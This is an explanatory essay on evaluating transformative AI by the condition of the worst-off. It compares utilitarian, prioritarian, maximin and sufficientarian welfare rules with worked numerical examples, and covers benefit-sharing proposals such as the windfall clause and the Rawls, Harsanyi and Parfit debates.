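# Judging Transformative AI by the Condition of the Worst-Off

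## What does it mean to judge AI by its effect on the worst-off?

Judging artificial intelligence (AI) by its effect on the worst-off means ranking the futures AI could bring by how well the people at the bottom would live, rather than by the total wealth AI would create. The worst-off are the people with the lowest well-being in a given outcome. Writers on AI ethics and policy apply the idea mostly to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The idea is part of a moral dispute, far older than computers, over how to weigh one person's gain against another's.

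Definitions of "transformative" AI vary in scope. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, quote a 2016 definition by Holden Karnofsky, which requires a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Their own definition is stricter and requires that machines working unaided do every economically valuable task better than humans. Under either definition, transformative AI creates a great deal of new income that has to go to someone.

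In a simplified world of ten people, each representing a tenth of humanity, nine now have $20,000 a year and one has $1,000. In a high-total future, AI firms develop at full speed and pay little tax, and the nine rise to $100,000 each while the tenth stays at $1,000. In a high-minimum future, heavier taxes and slower investment limit the nine to $60,000 each, but the tenth has $20,000. Total income is $901,000 in the high-total future and $560,000 in the high-minimum one. Someone who judges by aggregate gains (the total benefit, regardless of who receives it) picks the high-total future. Someone who judges by the worst-off picks the high-minimum future, as does someone who insists on a floor (a minimum level of income or well-being that an outcome should guarantee to everyone) of, say, $15,000.

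Economists can estimate how far taxes slow investment and what a given transfer would cost, but they cannot work out from those estimates how much of the nine people's income is worth giving up for the tenth person's extra $19,000. Growiec and his coauthors therefore impose no preference about how much inequality a society should accept, and examine only how policies would change it. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) sets a fiscal threshold for sharing the proceeds of automation, using a universal basic income as the yardstick, and states that its equations neither establish a duty to share nor determine who should receive the money. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) lists economic growth, income distribution and human well-being as separate items among nine "Grand Challenges", so a complete answer about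 growth would leave the other two open.

The choice between judging AI by the total and by the minimum matters in practice when growth doesn't reach everyone, and Growiec and colleagues give a reason to expect that it won't. Wages spread income fairly widely because each person has one brain to hire out, whereas people can accumulate capital without limit and leave it to their children. Growiec and colleagues cite US figures for the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything): 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and above 0.9 for ownership of public stock. If AI moves income from wages to the owners of machines and software, it moves income toward the few people who own most of the stock. Whole countries could lose as well. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative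 AI”*, describe an analysis by Athey and Morton in which AI raises productivity but can still lower welfare in the countries that import it, because workers there lose jobs and also pay a monopolist's prices.

### Outcomes, sharing schemes and training objectives

People can apply the standard to an outcome as a whole, to a scheme for sharing the gains, or to the objective developers train an AI system on. The ten-person comparison was about outcomes, where everything in the resulting world counts, whatever caused it.

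*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed a sharing scheme in which an AI firm makes a binding promise, in advance, to give away part of any extremely large future profits. Judging the clause by the worst-off means asking whether the money would reach them, and the proposal leaves that open. Under the proposal, the money should "benefit humanity broadly", and whoever distributes it should balance effectiveness, accountability, legitimacy and the interests of AI developers. Windfall clauses are one form of benefit sharing, which means deliberate efforts to spread AI's gains to people and countries that would otherwise miss them. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, from the AI policy research center GovAI, defines the international kind as efforts to support and speed up access to AI's benefits across borders.

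An alignment target is the set of values, preferences or principles that developers train an AI system to serve. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, lists six things a system might follow: a person's instructions, the intentions behind those instructions, the preferences their behavior reveals, the preferences they would have if rational and informed, their objective interests, or moral values. One of the moral options he lists is the aggregate interest of everyone, with extra weight for the worst-off.

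Success with one of these does not guarantee success with the others. Even if AI systems were entirely self-serving, a government could reach the high-minimum future by taxing their owners. An AI system that shows concern for the poor in every answer changes little for people who have no way to use it. A windfall fund could work as designed, pay the tenth person $100 a year, and leave the high-total future otherwise unchanged.

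### From "all of humanity" to the worst-off

The proposal grew out of a vaguer one. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, about machines far more capable than people, the philosopher Nick Bostrom put forward a "common good principle". Under this principle, as the online reading guide *Superintelligence 28* describes it, developers should build superintelligence only to benefit "all of humanity", and widely supported ethical ideals should guide the work. Part of the case for adopting the principle early is that nobody yet knows who will profit, so nobody has much reason to refuse. According to a commentary from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, most of the principle's value comes from setting this expectation before anyone has a strong selfish interest in violating it.

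"Benefiting all of humanity" can mean several things. If a higher average is enough, the high-total future passes easily, although one person in ten gains nothing. If each person must gain something, that future fails, but an extra $100 a year for the tenth person would repair it. If the phrase means a guaranteed minimum, the tenth person has to reach the floor, and neither the higher average nor the $100 is enough. One of the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, which AI researchers and others drew up in 2017, sets another standard based on the number of people who benefit. It says that AI should "benefit and empower as many people as possible", and nine in ten may well be as many as possible if the tenth is hard to reach. In *AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible* (Conn, 2018), a collection of reactions to this principle, the philosopher Patrick Lin objected that reasoning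 of this type could license severe harm to a small group for the sake of a net gain to everyone else.

Cullen O'Keefe, who led the windfall clause project, presented it as serving Bostrom's principle. In a talk on the project, he conceded that its goal of distributing the gains from AI "optimally" was underdefined and raised deep questions of moral and political philosophy.

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) distinguished giving everyone a share from guaranteeing everyone a floor. Their "universal benefit" gives everybody alive at the transition some share as compensation for risk, since even a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would be exposed to the danger of its going catastrophically wrong. Their "epsilon-magnanimity" means giving a tiny fraction of total resources (epsilon is the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity),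 which in a rich enough world could fund a floor well above zero. In their example, 5 percent of world output would pay everyone on Earth $40,000 a year, which would first require output to grow 50- to 75-fold. They argue that in an extreme case it might not matter much whether a super-rich state gave away 0.1 percent or 10 percent, as long as it gave something.

The same is true of the ten-person world. In the high-total future, the other nine could raise the tenth person to $20,000 by giving about $2,100 each. So choosing between a higher total and a higher minimum is hard only if something prevents that transfer, whether that is weaker incentives to invest or unwillingness to pay.

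In 2020, Gabriel asked what principles people would choose for AI if they did not know what place in society they would occupy, a thought experiment he borrowed from the political philosopher John Rawls. He suggested that such people might oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose by it, and that a strong version of the principle they would then choose is that AI must bring the greatest benefit to the least well off. Applied worldwide, this principle means that AI "would need to benefit the world's worst-off people" before anyone could call it value-aligned. A safe and perfectly obedient system would fail this test if it benefited only the rich. Gabriel did not fully endorse the principle, but presented it as one possible result of one of three procedures for choosing principles fairly. Another procedure looks for common ground, for instance in human rights, and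 the third combines people's views by voting and similar methods.

*Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (Gabriel, 2022) is firmer and narrower in scope. It applies Rawls's principles to AI that has become part of a society's "basic structure", meaning the major institutions that assign rights and shape people's life chances. Gabriel's examples include software that helps decide who gets bail, welfare payments or a loan. Under these principles, such a system fails if it makes the most disadvantaged worse off in absolute terms, however efficient it is. To meet the full standard, it must also leave the worst-off at least as well-off as any alternative design would. Gabriel also rejects letting firms build what they like and compensating the losers later, because self-respect is among the goods that Rawls wanted institutions to distribute fairly, and a cash transfer may not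 restore it.

The most recent statement is less demanding but applies to everyone. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that every person on Earth has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, through goods or services they can actually use rather than a theoretical opportunity. They accept that some people, including inventors, may have larger claims, but they reject a right to exclusive benefit.

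### A floor is not equality

Inequality statistics are a poor way to track the worst-off. Everyone can have at least $20,000 however rich the richest are. A world in which all ten people have $1,000 is perfectly equal, and its minimum is the same as in the high-total future. Growiec and colleagues divide each person's income by the average so that proportional growth leaves their measure of inequality unchanged. If AI doubled all ten incomes, that measure would stay the same even though the poorest person's income had doubled.

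Wanting a floor also differs from wanting the minimum to be as high as possible. Someone who asks only for a $15,000 floor has no further complaint once everyone has that much, however much richer the world becomes. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh call such claims "capped". They argue that claims to technology based on human rights end once people's basic needs are no longer in question, while claims based on fairness or beneficence continue.

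"The worst-off" is also ambiguous. Bostrom and colleagues describe a random reshuffle in which everybody draws someone else's position from an urn. People who are poor today would gain on average, but somebody would still draw the $1,000 position. The reshuffle is therefore an improvement if we judge it by its effect on the people who are at the bottom now, but not if we judge it by the lowest position in each outcome. Gabriel's phrase from 2020 could have either meaning.

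Inequality may still matter indirectly. If poor people lose self-respect or political influence when others grow vastly richer, they are worse off even if their incomes stay the same.

### Income, well-being and the value of a dollar

Income is a popular measure of well-being because statisticians can count it, but it is a rough one. According to Gabriel's 2020 paper, the most widespread accounts of well-being also include health, security, nutrition, education, autonomy, relationships and a sense of self-worth. Two people on $1,000 a year live very different lives if only one of them has a clinic nearby. AI could further weaken the link between income and well-being. A free medical chatbot may improve someone's health without raising their income, and Agrawal and colleagues report that current output statistics miss digital goods with no price. Asking people what they want is not a reliable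 solution either. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had few opportunities may come to accept deprivation and hope for little.

Income also differs from well-being because each extra dollar adds less to a person's well-being than the dollar before. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility, and it matters to anyone who adds up benefits, whether or not they have special concern for the poor. An extra $1,000 means food and medicine to someone who has $1,000, and very little to someone who has $100,000. A common simplification treats every doubling of income as equally valuable. On that assumption, the extra $1,000 is worth about 70 times as much to the poorer person.

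This can change which future has more total well-being. Moving from the high-total to the high-minimum future takes the tenth person from $1,000 to $20,000, a gain of about 4.3 doublings. Each of the other nine drops from $100,000 to $60,000 and loses about 0.74 of a doubling, or 6.6 for the nine together, so the high-total future still has more well-being. If the nine had dropped only to $80,000, their combined loss would have been about 2.9 doublings, and the high-minimum future would have had more total well-being despite having less money. The two futures would be about equal in well-being if the nine dropped to $72,000.

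Bostrom and colleagues argue that because extra money brings diminishing returns and nobody knows who will profit from superintelligence, most people have a selfish reason to back an insurance-like scheme that would redistribute some of the gains. However, *Superintelligence 28* records Bostrom's caveat that returns could diminish more slowly in future, for instance if money could buy extra years of life and not just more entertainment than people have time for.

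Total well-being alone can therefore justify directing AI's gains to the poor. But a person who judges by the worst-off would choose the high-minimum future even with the nine at $60,000, when the other future has more total well-being.

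## How do the rival standards rank the same outcomes?

Economists write standards of this kind as social welfare functions, which are rules for ranking lists of numbers, where each number is one person's well-being. *Prioritarianism in Practice* (Adler and Norheim, 2022) describes how a government could use one. An analyst turns each possible result of a policy into such a list, then uses the function to rank the lists from best to worst. Rules that sound only slightly different in words can rank the same lists very differently.

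The three futures below each contain four groups of equal size. The numbers measure well-being rather than dollars, so they already allow for diminishing marginal utility. The threshold for having enough is 10.

| | Poorest group | Second | Third | Richest group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future A | 2 | 10 | 40 | 100 | 152 |
| Future B | 8 | 16 | 30 | 50 | 104 |
| Future C | 12 | 12 | 14 | 20 | 58 |

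In Future A, a boom makes the top group extremely well off and leaves the bottom group at a well-being level of 2. Future C has far less total well-being, but nobody is below 12. The groups are the same size, so the arithmetic can treat each one as a single person.

### Sums with and without extra weight

The utilitarian rule adds up everyone's well-being:

W = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

W is the outcome's score, w₁ is the first person's well-being, and n is the number of people. Future A comes first with 152.

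Prioritarians hold that a benefit of a given size matters more the worse off its recipient is. They also add, but they first pass each person's level through a curve, f, that keeps rising while it gets flatter:

W = f(w₁) + f(w₂) + … + f(wₙ)

f(w) = w^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or ln w when γ = 1

The priority parameter γ (gamma) sets how much extra weight the worse-off get, and ln is the natural logarithm. Dividing by 1−γ keeps the curve rising when γ is above 1. If γ is 0, the formula is the utilitarian sum. If γ is above 0, a small gain to someone at level w counts in proportion to 1/w^γ. A small gain to a person at 2 then counts about 7 times as much as the same gain to a person at 100 if γ is 0.5, 50 times if γ is 1, and 2,500 times if γ is 2.

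At γ = 0.5, f(w) is twice the square root of w. Future A scores 2.83 + 6.32 + 12.65 + 20 = 41.80, and Future B scores 5.66 + 8 + 10.95 + 14.14 = 38.75. At γ = 1, adding logarithms gives the same ranking as multiplying the levels. The products are 80,000 for A, 192,000 for B and 40,320 for C. At γ = 2, f(w) is −1/w, so A scores −(0.5 + 0.1 + 0.025 + 0.01) = −0.635. Whenever γ is above 1, scores are negative, and the best score is the one closest to zero. Only scores in the same row of the table are comparable.

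| γ | Future A | Future B | Future C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 152 | 104 | 58 | A |
| 0.5 | 41.80 | 38.75 | 30.28 | A |
| 0.7 | 34.11 | 33.90 | 29.60 | A |
| 0.75 | 34.58 | 34.73 | 31.09 | B |
| 1 | 11.29 | 12.17 | 10.60 | B |
| 2 | −0.635 | −0.241 | −0.288 | B |
| 3 | −0.1304 | −0.0105 | −0.0107 | B |
| 3.1 | −0.1151 | −0.00796 | −0.00791 | C |

A and B swap ranks when γ is about 0.73, and C overtakes B when γ is about 3.08. Two prioritarians can therefore apply the same formula to the same facts and, by using different values of γ, disagree about which future is best. Adler and Norheim accordingly call prioritarianism "an entire family" of rules.

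Adler and Norheim identify prioritarian rules as those that meet three conditions. Under the Pareto condition, an outcome is better if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody. Under the Pigou-Dalton condition, moving well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement if it narrows the gap between them and affects nobody else. Under separability, people who fare equally well in both outcomes do not affect the ranking. The utilitarian sum fails Pigou-Dalton because such a transfer leaves the total unchanged, and a rule that penalizes inequality as such fails separability.

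Many curves rise and flatten, so the power formula needs a further justification. *Markets Beyond Nash Welfare for Leontief Utilities* (2018), a computer science paper, writes the same family with an exponent ρ, equal to 1−γ, and lists conditions that only this family meets. Besides conditions like those above, the usual proof requires that multiplying everyone's well-being by the same number never change a ranking. The unit of measurement is then irrelevant, but the zero point still matters. If researchers moved the zero so that every level in the example rose by 10, the products at γ = 1 would be 1,320,000 for A and 1,123,200 for B, and A would come first. A value of γ therefore means little unless researchers define zero well-being.

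### What a given γ commits people to

Very large gains at the top affect the ranking differently on either side of γ = 1. At γ = 1, Future A would overtake Future B if its richest group rose from 100 to anything above 240. At γ = 2, no gain to that group could put A ahead, because the group's contribution to the score, currently −0.01, could never rise above zero. A could reach −0.625 at best. This difference matters more than exactly where the crossing points lie if a technology might multiply its owners' incomes many times over.

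*Double Threshold Prioritarianism*, a paper on setting priorities in health care, notes that the formula allows unlimited aggregation, meaning that enough small benefits to well-off people outweigh a grave loss to someone badly off. At γ = 2, one person's fall from 8 to 2 lowers the total by 0.375 points, while another person's rise from 50 to 51 adds about 0.0004, so it takes 957 such rises to outweigh the fall.

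Nebel and Stefánsson, in *Calibration Dilemmas in the Ethics of Distribution*, show that mild-looking choices over small amounts can imply extreme ones over large amounts. In their example, someone prefers two people at 50 each to one at 49.1 and the other at 51, which gives up only 0.1 of total well-being. If this person would make the same choice at every level, then under any prioritarian formula they must also prefer an equal pair to one in which one person is 8 units lower and the other is higher by any amount. With the power formula, the single choice at 50 is enough for a similar result. It requires a γ of about 5.6, which makes 50 each better than 43 for one person and a billion for the other.

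Surveys don't settle the number either. Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, asked 2,068 UK adults how much it matters to raise someone's life satisfaction by one point on a scale from 0 to 10, depending on where that person starts. They fixed the value of a rise from 2 to 3 at 100, and the median answer for a rise from 9 to 10 was 49. Fitting the power formula to the answers gave a γ of 0.48, which would put Future A first. A fifth of the respondents said the questions made no sense at all, and their answers showed no priority for the worse-off. Answers from the people who understood the questions best gave a γ between 0.6 and 0.7, which would still put A first.

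Other ways of asking produce much higher values. Layard and Oparina cite studies in which people's choices between imaginary societies with different income distributions imply values from 1 to over 3. Because the choices were about income, these values must partly reflect the diminishing value of money rather than priority for the badly off. They also describe an experiment in which 300 UK adults chose between gambles over life satisfaction. A rise from 8 to 10 was worth between about 2 and 13 percent of a rise from 2 to 4, depending on how the researchers combined the answers. Under the power formula, this implies a γ of roughly 1.8 to 3.3, a range that includes both B and C. Layard and Oparina call the choice of γ an ethical question with no scientific answer, and the spread of results supports that view.

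### Ranking by the lowest level

Maximin ranks outcomes by the level of the worst-off person alone:

W = the smallest of w₁, w₂, …, wₙ

The scores are 2 for A, 8 for B and 12 for C, so C comes first. But maximin ties Future C with a Future D whose levels are 12, 30, 40 and 50, although D is better for three groups and worse for none. Leximin breaks such ties by comparing the outcomes' lowest levels, then their second lowest if the lowest are equal, and so on. D wins on the second lowest level, with 30 against 12. As γ rises, the prioritarian ranking of any fixed set of outcomes approaches leximin's. Adler and Norheim point out that no single numerical score can express leximin, which makes it harder to use when a policy's results are uncertain.

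*A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (2025) shows that weighting people by rank, with the poorest weighted most, can work badly in large populations, although it looks like a milder alternative. If each person has 1 percent more weight than the next-richer person, the poorest has about 21,000 times the weight of the thousandth-poorest. In a population of 100 million, the well-being of nearly everyone, including millions of very poor people, then counts for almost nothing.

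### Welfare functions in models of advanced AI

Economists have begun to write these rules into models of AI that makes society's main decisions. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much risk of catastrophe faster growth could justify, and consider what such an AI might maximize if it did care about people. In their "Benthamite" case it maximizes welfare summed over everyone, so a larger population counts in its favor. In the "Millian" case it maximizes average welfare, and in the "Rawlsian" case only the consumption of the least well-off person counts. One formula covers all three. At each moment, welfare is

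N^ν × u( [c₁^μ + c₂^μ + … + c_N^μ]^(1/μ) )

Here N is the number of people, c₁ is the first person's consumption, and u converts consumption into utility. ν (nu) runs from 0 to 1 and sets how much population size matters. μ (mu) sets the aversion to inequality and corresponds to 1−γ. At μ = 1 only total consumption matters, and in the limit as μ falls toward minus infinity only the smallest consumption matters. The full model adds up this value over time, with a discount for later years and for the chance that humanity has died out by then.

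If the AI could redistribute freely, the Rawlsian version would equalize consumption. As in the ten-person world, a planner has to choose between a higher total and a higher minimum only if something prevents free redistribution.

With μ = 1, Growiec and Prettner apply u to total consumption instead of adding up each person's utility. This makes the function less favorable to the poor than ordinary utilitarianism, under which a dollar is worth more to a poor person. Their numerical results do not use μ. For these, Growiec and Prettner apply a curve of the same shape as the prioritarian one to humanity's total consumption, with a parameter θ between 0.7 and 2 that describes attitudes to risk and to consumption at different dates. The results concern how much danger is worth accepting for growth, and would be the same whoever received the growth. Growiec and Prettner also warn that any parameters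 an AI used would differ from those of some people, so even an AI aligned in principle could produce bad outcomes for many.

### Counting who has enough

Sufficientarians hold that what matters most is that everyone reaches a threshold, written here as θ, which now has nothing to do with risk. There are two simple ways to turn this into a ranking:

Headcount = the number of people with wᵢ ≥ θ

Total shortfall = the sum of θ − wᵢ over everyone below θ

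A higher headcount is better, and so is a lower shortfall. With the threshold θ at 10, all four groups reach it in Future C and three do in both A and B, so the headcount ranks C first and ties A and B. The poorest group is at 2 in A and 8 in B, so the shortfall is 8 in A, 2 in B and 0 in C. Ranked by shortfall, C is first, B second and A third.

The headcount can get worse when the poorest are helped. Suppose that in Future A a government takes one unit from the group at 10 and gives it to the group at 2. The levels are now 9 and 3, and the narrower gap is an improvement under the Pigou-Dalton condition. But the headcount drops from three to two, while the total shortfall stays at 8. An official whose target was the headcount would do best to help people just under the line instead of the group at 2.

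Oddly, the headcount follows from a principle that sounds like extreme concern for the worst-off. Chambers and Ye (2023), in *Haves and Have-Nots*, call this principle "sufficientarian judgment". It holds that if everyone starts with the same amount and a change to Alice's share makes society worse, no change to Bob's share can make up for it, even partly. They prove that a complete and consistent ranking must be a headcount if it follows this principle, treats people alike and satisfies separability.

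The proof begins by supposing that there are three distinct grades of life: high, middle and low. Alice and Bob both start in the middle, and Alice then falls to low, which makes society worse. Under sufficientarian judgment, raising Bob from middle to high cannot now improve matters. But under separability, Bob's rise must count the same whatever Alice has, and it plainly counts as an improvement when she is well off. The two conditions conflict unless there are at most two grades, enough and not enough, in which case outcomes can be ranked only by how many people have enough. Chambers and Ye also relax sufficientarian judgment so that Bob's gain may count for something but can never fully make up for Alice's loss. For two people, the rankings that remain possible are versions of leximin.

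Chambers and Ye do not assume a threshold, and their result does not establish where one should be. Basili, Savaglio and Vannucci (2026), in *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings*, object that the result does not even require a minimum, because a rule that counted the people below some maximum level of wealth would satisfy the same conditions. They start from a yes-or-no judgment about whether each person has enough, and require that having more never turns a yes into a no. Their framework also allows different ways of having enough, such as two combinations of health and schooling where neither is better in every respect.

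Basili and colleagues then define rankings by how far people fall short, which many sufficientarians prefer as a guide to policy. One ranking adds up the gaps. Another compares the largest gaps first and uses the next largest to break ties. Suppose two people are each 4 units short in one outcome, and one person is 6 short in another. The second outcome is better by total gap (6 against 8), but the first is better by largest gap (4 against 6). The total-gap ranking depends mainly on the condition that adding the same gaps to both outcomes leaves their order unchanged. The largest-gap ranking depends on a condition that favors narrowing the difference between the people with the largest gaps.

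These comparisons keep the population fixed. "Critical-level sufficientarianism", by Walter Bossert, Susumu Cato and Kohei Kamaga, extends the idea to outcomes with different numbers of people. The critical level is the level of well-being at which adding a person makes an outcome neither better nor worse, and in the simplest version it equals the threshold. People below the threshold have absolute priority, so well-being above it matters only when two outcomes are equally good below it. Unlike the plain shortfall, this rule can distinguish between two outcomes in which everyone has enough.

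### Where to put the threshold

The choice of threshold can affect the ranking as much as γ does. When the threshold rises from 10 to 13, the headcount is three for B and two each for A and C, so Future C falls from first place to a tie for last. At 40, the headcount is two for A, one for B and none for C. The ranking by total shortfall is less sensitive to the threshold, but it can change too. With a threshold of 20, the shortfall is 28 for A, 16 for B and 22 for C, which favors B, while a threshold of 60 favors A.

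Rules that combine a threshold with a sum also give rankings that depend on where the threshold is set. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) describes a function that is maximin until the worst-off person reaches a threshold, and a plain sum after that. With the threshold at 10, Future C is the only one whose worst-off person reaches it, so C ranks first. At 8, Future B also meets the threshold and ranks above C, with a sum of 104 to C's 58. *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* combines the total shortfall with average well-being, which requires a weight as well as a threshold. With a threshold of 10, Future A ranks first until the shortfall has two-thirds of the weight, B ranks first from there to about 85 percent, and C ranks first above that.

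Basili and colleagues find the literature "almost silent" on how to choose the threshold. The few proposals they cite include asking what a compassionate and impartial spectator would decide, and leaving the choice to fair democratic procedures. Some philosophers use two or more thresholds, such as one for basic needs and a higher one for a contented life, but they then have to choose a value for each.

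They propose choosing the threshold by vote. They prove that under some voting rules, including simple majority with an odd number of voters, nobody has a reason to misstate their view, as long as each voter prefers thresholds closer to their own ideal. On a single scale, this means taking the middle proposal. If three voters propose 8, 10 and 13, the result is 10, and the voter who wants 13 gains nothing by asking for 50. But the result depends on who votes. If the voter who proposed 8 dropped out and two people who wanted 40 joined, the middle proposal would be somewhere between 13 and 40, and Future C would no longer rank first by headcount.

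## Which standard do the moral arguments favour?

A vote can fix a threshold for the people who take part in it, but philosophers have looked for reasons that would hold for anyone. The best-known argument on behalf of the worst-off comes from John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", where nobody knows their own class, talents or income. His argument has four premises:

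1. Rules are fair if free and equal people would agree to them without knowing which place in society they would occupy.
2. People behind the veil have no basis for estimating their chances of ending up rich or poor.
3. They have a great deal to lose, because some places in society are intolerable, and much less to gain above a decent minimum.
4. Anyone facing a choice like that should pick the option whose worst result is best.

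Rawls concluded that they would choose the difference principle, which allows inequalities only if they bring the greatest benefit to the least well-off.

The difference principle is narrower than the maximin rule. Rawls meant it for a society's major institutions, and he measured people's positions by goods such as income and wealth, not by well-being. Timmer (2021) points out in *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism* that equal basic liberties come first in Rawls's theory, then equal opportunity, and only then the distribution of resources, which the difference principle governs. A government that raised the poorest people's incomes by taking away their right to vote would be unjust under Rawls's theory.

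The economist Harsanyi, one of Rawls's main critics, had used a similar device before him and reached utilitarianism. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), he argued that people who don't know who they will be should treat every position as equally likely. A rational person then chooses the highest expected utility, which is the average of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. With equal chances of being anyone, people behind the veil would therefore choose the society with the highest average utility.

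Harsanyi thought maximin was absurd as a rule for risky choices. In his example, a New Yorker has a dull, badly paid job offer at home and an excellent one in Chicago, but would have to fly there to take it. The worst result of flying is death in a crash, so a person who followed maximin would stay in New York, however safe the plane was.

Harsanyi's chooser can still care a great deal about the worst-off without following maximin. In the ten-person world, the high-total future offers a nine-in-ten chance of $100,000 and a one-in-ten chance of $1,000, while the high-minimum future offers $60,000 and $20,000 at the same odds. Someone who values every doubling of income equally chooses the high-total future. A more cautious person, whose utility is minus one divided by income in thousands of dollars, chooses the high-minimum future because its expected utility is −0.020, compared with −0.109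 for the high-total future.

Rawls replied that he meant maximin for choosing a society's basic institutions, not for everyday decisions. That answers the airplane example but doesn't show why people behind the veil should refuse to assign probabilities. In *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, Moehler (2018) argues that Rawls left probabilities out to model autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, whereas Harsanyi included them to model an impersonal view that adds everyone's utility together. On this reading, their disagreement was not a technical one about rational choice.

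In *Another Defence of the Priority View*, Derek Parfit (2012) makes a related complaint about Harsanyi's version. He describes utilitarianism as roughly self-interested rationality plus impartiality, so a choice that combines those two was always likely to favor it. Suppose a policy puts a heavy burden on one person to give small benefits to many people who are already better off. It is a poor answer to tell her that she would have accepted the gamble if she hadn't known who she was. Rawls also designed his version of the choice, so he is open to the same suspicion. The veil makes each side's assumptions easier to see, but we can't use it to decide which assumptions to accept.

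Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987), in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, tested the choice on real people. Small groups discussed several principles for distributing income and tried to find one that every member could accept. Members knew that the principle would affect their own pay, but they didn't know which income class they would draw. The researchers took two predictions from Rawls, that groups would agree unanimously and that they would choose the difference principle. Groups did tend to agree, but on a compromise that maximised average income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum income.

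The result counts against the idea that people naturally choose maximin when they don't know their place. It is weaker evidence about what is just, because participants risked losing part of a session's pay, whereas Rawls's argument depends on the risk of outcomes that nobody could bear for a lifetime. Groups that wanted a floor also had to decide how high to set it, which the idea of a floor doesn't determine.

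### Priority without equality

Parfit's own argument, in *Equality or Priority?*, starts from cases where nobody is ignorant of anything. He borrows one from Thomas Nagel about a parent with two children, one healthy and one with a painful handicap. If the family moves to a city, the healthy child's well-being will be 20 and the other's 10. If they move to a suburb, the levels will be 25 and 9. Nagel thought it more urgent to help the second child, which favors the city, although the healthy child would be 5 units worse off there than in the suburb and the other only 1 unit better off.

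One explanation is that inequality is bad in itself. Parfit's levelling-down objection is that anyone who believes this must consider some terrible events to be improvements in one way. If a disaster reduced the better-off to everyone else's level, it would eliminate inequality without helping anybody. Blinding everyone who can see would also remove an inequality.

His alternative is the priority view, that benefits matter more the worse off their recipients are. It gives the same reason for choosing the city without implying that levelling down is good in any way. Parfit compares the badly off to climbers, who find it harder to breathe the higher they go, whether or not other people are lower down. Similarly, the reason to help the badly off is their own low level, and it would be just as strong if nobody else were doing better.

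Parfit argues that priority explains our judgments better than equality does. Both can explain why we think a smaller benefit to a worse-off person can matter more than a larger one to somebody else, but only equality implies that levelling down is good in some respect.

Many egalitarians reply that equality is only one of their values, and that levelling down is worse all things considered. In 2012, Parfit answered that this misses the point, because the objection is to finding anything good in levelling down at all. But he conceded that the objection isn't decisive, since it is not absurd to think that equal misery is good in one way.

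The philosopher Ingmar Persson has argued that prioritarians face the objection too. Lara Buchak's *Relative Priority* shows how the charge arises by splitting any prioritarian score into average well-being and a remainder that looks like a penalty for inequality. Suppose two people have well-being of 100 and 36, and the score averages the square roots. The roots are 10 and 6, which average 8, so the outcome is exactly as good as one with both people at 64. Their actual average is 68, and the difference of 4 is the apparent penalty. If the better-off person drops to 36, the penalty falls to zero, which seems to make the drop good in one way.

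Prioritarians can answer that the penalty is only the result of a subtraction. In their own sum, the better-off person's contribution falls from 10 to 6 and nothing rises. Persson's objection works only if the penalty is a separate bad thing, and prioritarians need not say it is. But they do say that a benefit to a poor person has moral value beyond what it is worth to her, and this extra value isn't good for anyone. People who reject equality because they think everything good must be good for somebody have the same reason to be uneasy about priority.

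### Weight by rank

Buchak's own proposal avoids the extra value. On her "relative priority" view, a unit of well-being is worth the same at every level, but the worse-off members of a society count for more when we judge how well that society is doing. With three people at 100, 200 and 300, she gives the lowest a weight of 5/9, the middle one 3/9 and the highest 1/9. The result is about 156, compared with 200 if all three were at 200. She compares this to judging a chain, where the weakest link counts for more than the others even though its own strength doesn't depend on them.

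Buchak argues in part that ordinary prioritarians treat a lone person oddly. If Ann is the only person in the world, rising from 100 to 200 is worth as much to her as rising from 200 to 300. Yet a prioritarian stranger who cares only about Ann has a stronger reason to help with the rise from 100. On Buchak's view, the stranger has equally strong reasons to help with either rise, because a lone person always has a weight of 1.

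The most awkward feature of relative priority is that its ranking of two options can depend on people whom the choice doesn't affect. Suppose the first option puts Ann at 125 and Bob at 200, the second puts Ann at 100 and Bob at 300, and Cecil is at 150 either way. With weights of 5 for the worst-off person, 3 for the next and 1 for the best-off, the first option wins by 1,275 to 1,250. If Cecil is at 0 instead, the first option loses by 575 to 600, because Ann is no longer the worst-off and her weight falls from 5 to 3. It seems strange that Cecil should make a difference if he lives on an undiscovered continent.

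Buchak replies that Cecil's level affects which option is better for all three people, himself included, but not which is better for Ann and Bob as a group. This is consistent, but it means we have to decide whose good we are trying to promote before we can rank any options. Ordinary priority doesn't require that decision, which is an advantage in judging a technology that affects people who will never meet. Rank weights can also give almost no weight to nearly everyone in a very large population.

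### How much weight should "enough" have?

In 1987, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that it matters morally that each person has enough, not that everyone has the same. He supported this with an example in which ten people each need five units of medicine to live, but there are only forty units. If everyone gets an equal share of four units, all ten die, while unequal shares can save eight. Frankfurt also held that if everyone had enough, it would not matter morally who had more.

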